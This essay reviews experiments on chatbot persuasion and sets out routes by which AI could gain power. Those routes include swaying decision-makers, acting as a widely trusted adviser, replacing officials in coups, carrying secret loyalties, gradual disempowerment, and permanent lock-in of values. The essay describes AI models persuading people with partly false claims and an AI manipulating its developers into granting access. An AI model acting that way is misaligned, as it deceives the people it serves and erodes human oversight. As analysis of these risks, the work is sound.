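The largest experiments come from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect, in points, is the average final rating of people the AI tried to persuade minus the average final rating of people it did not try to persuade.

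Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

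The experiments also tested, on a small scale, the argument that an AI could become superhuman at persuasion by practising on huge numbers of people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added about 2.3 points for two open models and made one of them, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The gain for the leading commercial models was only about 0.6 points.

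So practice helps, but this much practice did not produce a large improvement. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a scenario with 30 million practice chats, about 500 times as many. Choosing among 12 drafts also can't produce a kind of argument the chatbot would never have drafted. A system that changed its whole approach in response to practice might therefore gain more.

Personalizing messages helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and political party. On average, this increased persuasion by 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results count against the idea that personal data is the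 main source of a chatbot's persuasive power today. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that has read someone's messages for ten years, because it would know far more about that person than the models in these experiments did.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear evidence that interaction made AI more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

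Models were most persuasive when they offered facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. A model told to supply information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two methods that political campaigners have studied closely did worse than that plain instruction: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

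The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, and the less accurate it tended to be. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, because one model that researchers told to make things up became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of its claims that were false by only 2.5 percentage points, but the result is consistent with the errors being a side effect of producing more facts quickly.

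The researchers estimate that a system combining the best model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be false.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

The experiments with 76,977 people did not include any human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with exceptionally persuasive people. Across four experiments, the chatbots and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with the 6,923 people they were trying to persuade. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning that they published their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

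The first three experiments used the same 0–100 scale with ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement, chatted by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was human. Other participants had a control chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The control is needed because people's answers can drift when they answer the same question twice, and because a pleasant chat might make anyone more agreeable. If ratings rise from 40 to 54 after a persuasive conversation and from 40 to 41 after the control chat, the persuasive effect is 13 points.

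The AIs were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and they were told to rely on information. The humans they competed against ranged from ordinary survey participants to finalists and semi-finalists of major international debating competitions, including four world champions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
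| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters also chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the top performer won £1,000. During coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how well each of their own conversations had gone and find out what the AI would have written at any point in them. They then wrote longer replies with more facts, but their 1.0-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

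The table understates how much the gap narrowed. The AI's lead of 4.6 points over the uncoached debaters comes from an analysis that pools all three experiments, whereas its lead of 4.1 points over the coached debaters comes from their experiment alone. Compared both times with the AI conversations in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. These individual estimates are rough because each persuader had only about 8 to 25 conversations on average. Still, if a few people had been far better than the AI, they would probably have stood out.

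An average of 13 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people changed sides. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. AI was therefore more persuasive than the best humans tested in this setting, but about half of the initial opponents still did not support the position, so the result falls far short of showing that AI could persuade most people of any conclusion.

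### When the AI had to write like a human

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and began replying almost instantly. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AIs to replies of about 55 words that arrived after about 92 seconds.

When the researchers restricted the length and speed of the AI's responses, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference in persuasiveness was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Matching coached champions is still impressive, but the result suggests that the AI had won by writing more. Because both restrictions were applied together, the result doesn't show which had more effect.

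Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims explains most of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. People who talked to the slowed AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

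That figure is a correlation, and the number of claims alone doesn't explain all the results. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. Something else in the debaters' replies must have made up for the difference, perhaps a better choice of points.

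Confident language does not seem to explain why the AIs were more persuasive than the humans in the 2026 experiments, because the AIs used words such as "completely" and "totally" less often. In the earlier quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues had found that such words were associated with greater persuasion and might explain part of Claude's lead.

The accuracy of claims mattered much less for persuasion than their quantity. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false was also nearly unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up.

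This is not very surprising, because checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour, and the whole conversation took about 14 minutes. Liu's quiz takers did learn to distrust a lying AI, but they sometimes already knew the right answer. Few people know the figures on, say, rail subsidies well enough to notice a wrong one.

### How much more a person could read

A persuasive advantage that depends on volume is limited by how much people can read. That limit may be near, according to a rough calculation that Hackenburg and colleagues do not make. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply over about 6.5 turns, or some 1,900 words. Reading that takes about eight minutes at 240 words a minute, a normal speed for an adult reading silently. That leaves six minutes of a typical conversation for thinking and typing.

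If the AI doubled the length of its replies, reading them would take 16 minutes, longer than the whole conversation lasted, and some participants were probably skimming already.

The AI could instead make more claims in the same number of words. The slowed AI made about one claim every 29 words, whereas the unrestricted AI made one every 52. At the slowed AI's rate, 1,900 words would hold about 65 claims. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If every tripling brought the same gain, going from 37 claims to 65 would add about two points. That assumes that the claims cause the persuasion and that people can take in facts at nearly twice the rate, both of which are doubtful.

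A much more capable system might persuade people without making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people: each claim might add a little, a long list might look like a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. If the third reason is correct, a system that could work out that argument in advance might achieve with one sentence what today's AIs achieve with 37 claims, and reading speed would hardly limit it.

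An AI would presumably use personal information to find that argument, but this information added very little persuasive effect in the 2025 experiments. Perhaps such an argument usually doesn't exist, or perhaps the models weren't good enough at using what they knew. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The AIs in the 2026 attitude experiments all used the same information strategy in short conversations with strangers, so the experiments also can't show how well a stronger system would do by earning someone's trust over several years or waiting for the right moment to speak.

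### Donations, and what was left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, rather than just move a slider on a survey. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

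People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people in the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was about three times as large, though this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

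This shows that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say they think. But the sums were tiny, and people had only just received the money. Giving away an extra 15 pence of an unexpected pound is much easier than signing up to pay £10 a month.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The people from the donation experiment received another pound about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

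The decline was probably fastest at the beginning. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. At that rate, an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but a small part of the effect seems to last. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

To hold a population's opinion 13 points away from where it would otherwise be, an AI would therefore have to keep talking to people. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect, only restore what had faded, or make people wary. The quiz takers became warier within ten questions, but only of an AI they had caught giving bad advice. Fading protects people less when the persuader needs something only once. The charity, for example, kept the first donations even though its donors were no more generous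 later.

### Conditions that favoured the persuaders

All these people had signed up for a study and were paid for their time. Participants in the 2025 study could have left after two turns and kept their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they weren't only waiting for it to end. Still, people who volunteer to discuss politics for money are more patient than people who are busy with something else, and a chatbot can't present 37 claims to someone who leaves the conversation after the first.

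In each conversation, the participants also heard only one persuader arguing for one position. A second AI told to argue the opposite position might have cancelled much of the effect. It might also have pointed out the false claims, which the participants could not spot themselves.

Some conditions put the human persuaders at a disadvantage, since they had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start a reply while their partner was writing. This may have hurt canvassers, who normally rely on voice and manner, more than debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might people the listener already knows and trusts. Being known as AIs would probably not have made the chatbots much less persuasive, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated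 does not reduce their persuasiveness.

Finally, the chatbots were instructed to persuade, so the results measure how well they can do it on request and provide little evidence about whether an AI would try to influence people for reasons of its own. Google DeepMind (2026) separates these questions in its tests of manipulation, measuring both "efficacy" (whether the attempt works) and "propensity" (how often a model uses manipulative tactics).

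### How developers classify the risk

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, originally included persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model would have reached the highest level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. That is close to total control, and no chatbot in these experiments came anywhere near it.

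In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, and Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument for it "entirely unpersuasive".

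The later experiments give OpenAI's reasoning some support, because most of the change in people's opinions wore off on its own. They also show that persuasion can be measured. Whether it can be remedied depends on what someone is persuaded to do. Unlike a voter, who can change her mind again, an engineer persuaded to give an AI internet access may not be able to take that access back.

The risk has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote the document partly to comply with European and Californian law. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring could catch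 a customer who runs an influence campaign, but it would come too late if a model manipulated its own developers before release.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In October it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new standard.

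In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the level as manipulative ability that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company still called the level exploratory in March 2026, and it kept harmful manipulation in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

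That version lists manipulation under misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks. The category fits a government that uses a chatbot for propaganda. An AI that persuaded people to pursue its own goals would be a case of misalignment, which the framework treats separately. The published definition also gives no figure for a "substantial" change in belief, so the company's evaluators would have to decide whether a 13-point change that mostly fades within a year is enough.

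## From changed minds to changed institutions

Most of a chatbot's effect on someone's opinion wears off within months, but before then the person may do something with lasting effects. A minister who signs a 20-year contract must still honour it after she loses her enthusiasm, and so must her successors, whom nobody persuaded. Courts, firms and newspapers also turn what a few people think at one moment into rulings, budgets and appointments that affect many others. An AI could therefore gain a great deal of power from a modest influence on people, and it might gain more by replacing them.

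### Two early accounts

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky briefly considered a world without a Sysop, in which AIs of roughly human ability do ordinary jobs. He expected Friendly AIs to act as an interest group that pushes society towards altruism. He also expected them to make political debates less biased by taking part, especially once people had come to respect them as fair and truthful. They would also make decisions altruistically, which he thought would help most if people handed over the decisions that humans keep getting wrong through personal bias.

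Yudkowsky imagined an AI at the advertising company DoubleClick that refuses to target cigarette adverts and tells its employer to "go buy a tool-level AI" instead. The employer could do that, so the AI's refusal would influence the company only if no obedient system did the job as well. Yudkowsky also assumed that the AI had good goals, although a dishonest adviser would gain more than an honest one from a reputation for fairness.

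Hibbard was less hopeful in 2003. He wrote that the dangerous AIs would be those able to develop "close personal relations with huge numbers of people", and that wealthy organisations would run them. He didn't explain how the relationships would turn into power, but an AI could have an advantage over politicians and broadcasters because it could know millions of people individually. A local politician may know a few hundred voters well, and a television station reaches millions without hearing from them. Hibbard expected the organisations to get the necessary ideas by hiring researchers or buying their work. Governments might seize the work, as he said they had done with research on cryptography in the 1970s.

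Yudkowsky's AI acts on its own values, while Hibbard's serves its owner. More recent writers describe a third possibility, in which firms and states adopt AI for ordinary reasons and people gradually lose their influence without anyone intending it. Making AIs reliably obedient would help against an AI with bad goals of its own, but it would also make AI more useful to a would-be dictator, and it would do little to stop the gradual loss of influence.

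### Persuading the few who decide

Suppose nine judges are about to rule, five to four, that an AI company must let inspectors examine its models. If an AI has a 10% chance of changing the mind of each judge in the majority, independently of the others, it has a 41% chance of changing at least one and so reversing the ruling. If the majority is seven to two, the AI has to change three minds, and its chance falls to about 3%. How much a fairly weak persuader matters therefore depends heavily on how close the vote already is.

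To use this route, an AI has to find out who will decide and which of them are wavering, get its argument to those people, and keep them convinced until they vote. In a court case, lower courts will then follow the ruling even if the judge who changed sides later regrets it.

Judges don't discuss pending cases with strangers, but they have clerks who summarise the papers. Ministers and company directors have advisers and staff who brief them. An AI that drafts these summaries or briefings could influence a decision without talking to the decision-maker, who might not know the AI was involved.

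People have long tried to win over judges and ministers, so most important institutions have some protection against this kind of influence. In court each side answers the other, judges publish their reasons, and a higher court can reverse a mistake. These protections work best when people decide slowly and in public. They are much less help to a general who has ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack, or to three executives who meet in private to decide whether a new model is safe to release. An AI acting for itself would have most to gain from persuading the executives, who may also be relying on the new model to help evaluate its own safety.

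### Becoming the adviser that everyone consults

When an institution relies on one trusted assistant, its members start to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 officials each estimate the cost of a railway, and each is typically off by 20%, some too high and some too low. If they work independently, the average will typically be off by 2%. If they all ask the same model, the average will be as wrong as the model, and the officials may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

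Small shifts can also add up in an election. If 300,000 out of a million voters ask one assistant about the candidates, and 2% of them switch from one candidate to the other as a result, the margin changes by 12,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. That would decide only a close election, but the losing party would have trouble proving that anything had happened, because the conversations were private and no two were alike.

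News organisations could suffer even if the assistant were perfectly honest. Readers and advertisers pay for reporting. If readers get a free summary of a council meeting from the assistant instead of reading the local paper, the paper may stop sending anyone to the meeting. The assistant would then have only the council's own account to summarise, with no reporter to check it.

Reliance on AI for news and politics was still limited in 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 7% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, including 15% of those under 25. Researchers including several from the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots around the 2024 general election for political information relevant to their vote. In their experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot gained about as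 much accurate knowledge as those who searched the internet. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that have not been instructed to persuade.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of harmful dependence, meaning conversations that could distort what users believed or valued, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were fewer than one in a thousand, though they were more common when people asked about topics such as relationships. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms, so a company that trains its models on user ratings could increase dependence without meaning to.

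Some politicians and civil servants have also begun to use these systems. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and some Swedish researchers and commentators criticised him for it. In May 2025 the British government announced that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Human experts checked its work. If ministers relied on such a tool without these checks, it would determine which public complaints reached them, and people whose complaints it missed would have no obvious way to find out.

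These examples show that people use AI for advice, but not that they depend on it. A prime minister who asks AI for a second opinion, for instance, already has another opinion to rely on. Surveys of AI use also can't show how often the advice changes people's minds, or whether people would notice if a model began to slant its answers.

### Doing the work of officials

Rulers can't do much without other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had seized power from President Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the elite unit assigned to the attack refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start. If machines had done the officers' work, the plotters would not have needed the officers' consent.

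Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 people, any of whom can stop it, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. The order gets through 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. Now suppose AIs that always obey take over 18 of those jobs. The order then gets through 0.9², or 81%, of the time, even though the two remaining people are as principled as before, because far fewer people can object.

This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but officials see the same documents and respond to the same pressures. Suppose half of these orders look legal and the other half look plainly illegal, and each person has a 2% chance of refusing an order that looks legal and an 18% chance of refusing one that looks illegal. The average chance of refusal is still 10%, but the 20 people now let the order through about 34% of the time, because refusals cluster in the same cases. With two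 people the figure is 82%, almost the same as before. A large staff therefore still provides a good deal of protection, but less than the assumption of independence implies.

It also assumes that nobody can replace a person who refuses. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy refused too, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals didn't save Cox's job, but they caused a public outcry that helped lead to Nixon's resignation. An official who refuses can tell a newspaper why, whereas someone could replace an AI that refuses without anyone outside the office hearing about it.

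AI officials might be even less independent than human ones. Twenty copies of one model, given the same order in the same circumstances, would probably all comply or all refuse. If the model refused 10% of the time, as the people did, the order would get through 90% of the time instead of 12%. If the model refused 99% of the time, it would be a better safeguard than the 20 people, but a ruler could keep rewording the request. If each wording had an independent 1% chance of success, 50 attempts would give him about a 39% chance of succeeding, with no risk that the copies that had refused would resign in protest.

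In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, might seize power this way in an established democracy. They describe three dangers. A head of government or military leader could replace staff with AIs loyal only to that leader. Someone who builds AIs could give them a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every safety test and then join a coup once the army has deployed them. A few people could also have exclusive access to AIs that are much better than humans at strategy, hacking, weapons design or persuasion.

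They want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share access to the most capable systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of the independence that copies of a single model lack. If three suppliers' models all had to approve an illegal order, and each independently refused 10% of the time, the order would get through 73% of the time, compared with 90% for a single model. This improvement is modest, so how reliably each model refused illegal orders would matter more.

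Anyone who tried this would run a serious risk. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a person who uses AIs to seize power has to trust them, because he can't easily use humans to control them. AIs with goals of their own could then take power for themselves. The commenter added that if the AIs handed power to the plotter as instructed, that would be evidence their makers had succeeded in controlling their goals. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but ambitious people have often accepted similar ones. Roman emperors relied for protection on a guard that murdered several of them, and many men still wanted to be emperor.

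Nobody has yet used AI to replace the officials whose refusal could stop a coup. In September 2025, however, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and said it would free government contracts from corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. An AI can't take a bribe for its family, which is an advantage in procurement. But whoever configures the system may then have the power to choose who gets a contract, so the public would still have to monitor that person.

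### A drift that nobody intends

Firms and governments might replace people with AI without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its civilisation this way, even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI ever sought power.

They begin with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control, because they can vote and choose what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI does all of this better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Direct control may then weaken too, because people with no wages have little to spend and a government that doesn't need its citizens has less to fear from them.

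Losses in one area would also cause losses in the others. Suppose the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxes on wages falls from 60% to 10%, and taxes on a few AI companies come to supply most of the rest. The government now stands to lose more if those companies move abroad than if workers hold a general strike, so ministers begin to write laws that suit the companies. Those laws make it easier to replace more workers, while AI-generated news and entertainment may persuade people that all this is normal. This could happen even if every minister, manager and customer acted sensibly.

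David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave the historical version of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He said Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those states needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies, so competition favoured democracy. On this view, competition could work against democracy once people were no longer useful.

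Need can't be the whole explanation, because many states support people who will never work or fight. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, while several countries that found oil under autocratic rulers have remained autocracies. This suggests that strong institutions can survive for a long time after a state comes to depend less on its people's work. But Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and engineers, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state needed nobody.

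*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. In the pathway it describes, widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. There may be no faulty model to repair, so much of the protection would have to come from how society introduces AI and provides for people.

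AIs could also gain some kinds of power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales mostly assumes that AIs will acquire substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. Money is one of his examples of power. If the economy grew fast enough, AIs and people could both become richer every year. But an AI that gained a majority of the votes in a parliament would take that majority from someone else. Bales also distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control from the loss of democratic control.

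Tom Davidson, who also writes about coups, has raised other objections to the argument about drift. Human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, he writes, and AIs with the right goals might govern much better, so refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake (Davidson, 2025, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*). He also thinks that because the problem would develop slowly, people could study it as it appeared and use capable AIs to help solve it, whereas a coup might be obvious only when it was too late. He concludes that researchers should work on coups and AI takeover now and leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later.

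His first objection depends on what it means for an AI to have the right goals. An AI that faithfully pursued humanity's interests would be a good candidate for power. But firms and government agencies will deploy most AIs, and an AI that does exactly what a tobacco company wants could be very well aligned with the company. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the second kind, so the two sides disagree less about the first kind than they seem to.

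Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like theirs leave out how people would react. He argues that feedback in these accounts only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Jedlička expects political movements for and against AI, differences between countries and sudden reversals. Some of the biggest disruptions might come before very advanced AI exists, as people react to the prospect of it. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

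This is a good reason to doubt that the drift would continue smoothly. But opposition works only if people have something to withhold. If dockers do 70% of a port's work, a strike will close it, but if they do only 5%, a strike may hardly slow it down. People would therefore have to resist while they still did most of the work, before the damage was obvious. Davidson's advice to wait is reasonable only if somebody can tell when that period is about to end, and nobody has proposed a reliable way to do so.

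### Rules that nobody can change

Very reliable enforcement could make a bad law harder to overturn, because many laws change after people break them. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879. In 1961 Estelle Griswold opened a birth-control clinic in New Haven, and the police arrested her. She appealed, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. If machines had made it impossible to hand over a contraceptive, there would have been no clinic and no arrest. Griswold might still have found another way to sue, but she would have had no patients to cite as evidence that the law did harm.

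Even the strictest human government changes when its rulers die and their successors want something else. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this source of change. They claim that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values and to build institutions that pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

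The first step is to store the values without errors. A charter kept in a single digital copy with a 1% chance of corruption each year will probably not survive a century intact. Suppose instead that there are eleven copies in different places, and every year a computer compares them and restores any damaged ones to match the majority. The charter is lost only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening in a million years is less than one in 2,000. The errors would not be independent if a war destroyed several sites at once, so the copies would have to be far apart and well defended.

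An institution can preserve the wording of its rules much more easily than their meaning. The text of the First Amendment to the US Constitution has stayed the same since 1791, but judges have greatly changed what it protects. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving AIs that understand what an institution's founders wanted. If later officials disagreed about how to apply a rule to a new situation, they could start up one of the original AIs and ask it. The same AIs could enforce the rules, and engineers could restore them from a backup if their goals began to drift.

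Restoring an AI from a backup also erases everything it has learned since. An institution that reset its AIs every year would keep its goals but might fall behind rivals whose AIs went on learning. If it let its AIs learn, it would need a way to update their knowledge without changing their goals. That would be easy if an AI's goals were stored in a separate file, but nobody knows how to separate goals from knowledge in today's language models. An institution with no rivals, such as a singleton, could learn more slowly, though it would still have to cope with natural events.

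The paper claims that such an institution is possible, which doesn't make it likely. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. They also accept that a worldwide catastrophe, or a deliberate effort by someone capable enough, could interrupt it. Agreements on this scale are rare, and a country that suspected the arrangement would last a million years would have a strong reason to bargain hard or refuse.

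Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. He called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, lists several developments that could have extremely persistent effects, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first people who never die. It presents these as possibilities, without much confidence that any of them will happen.

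### What each route needs compared with a Sysop

The routes differ greatly in how capable an AI would have to be and how much help it would still need from people.

| Route to power | What the AI must be able to do | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the few who decide | Argue about as well as a good lobbyist | Access to them, and officials who carry out the decision |
| Advising many people | Give useful answers on most subjects every day | Lasting trust, and little use of other sources |
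| Doing officials' work | Perform most government jobs, including those of police and soldiers in the case of a coup | Someone to give it the jobs |
| Making rules permanent | Keep its goals, apply them to new circumstances and defeat every challenger | Perhaps an agreement at the start, then nothing |
| Becoming a Sysop | Control matter throughout the solar system and judge every question of consent | Nothing |

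Chatbots already argue well enough to try the first route, and many people consult them. Neither route requires nanotechnology or a hard takeoff, so someone who agrees with Hanson or Thorstad about the pace of progress could still worry about both. Replacing officials would require AIs that do whole jobs reliably, along with robots or weapons if the officials carry guns. Those jobs demand far more than drafting letters and sorting complaints, but a slow takeoff would be enough to produce AIs that can do them.

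A slow takeoff would also leave time to undo some of the damage. A newspaper can expose an AI adviser that slants its answers, and a legislature can bring back human officials as long as people still know how to do the work. A government that closes its training colleges to save money may lose that option within a generation, even if its AIs have always followed instructions.

An institution that made its rules permanent would come closest to a Sysop, because it would need to stay ahead of everyone who might challenge it. But it could be much cruder. The Sysop needs its enormous powers mainly to protect each person from all the others, and an institution whose only aim was to stay in charge could leave people to protect themselves. It would not have to monitor every atom or prevent every assault, and might tolerate much ordinary crime as long as nobody could threaten its control.
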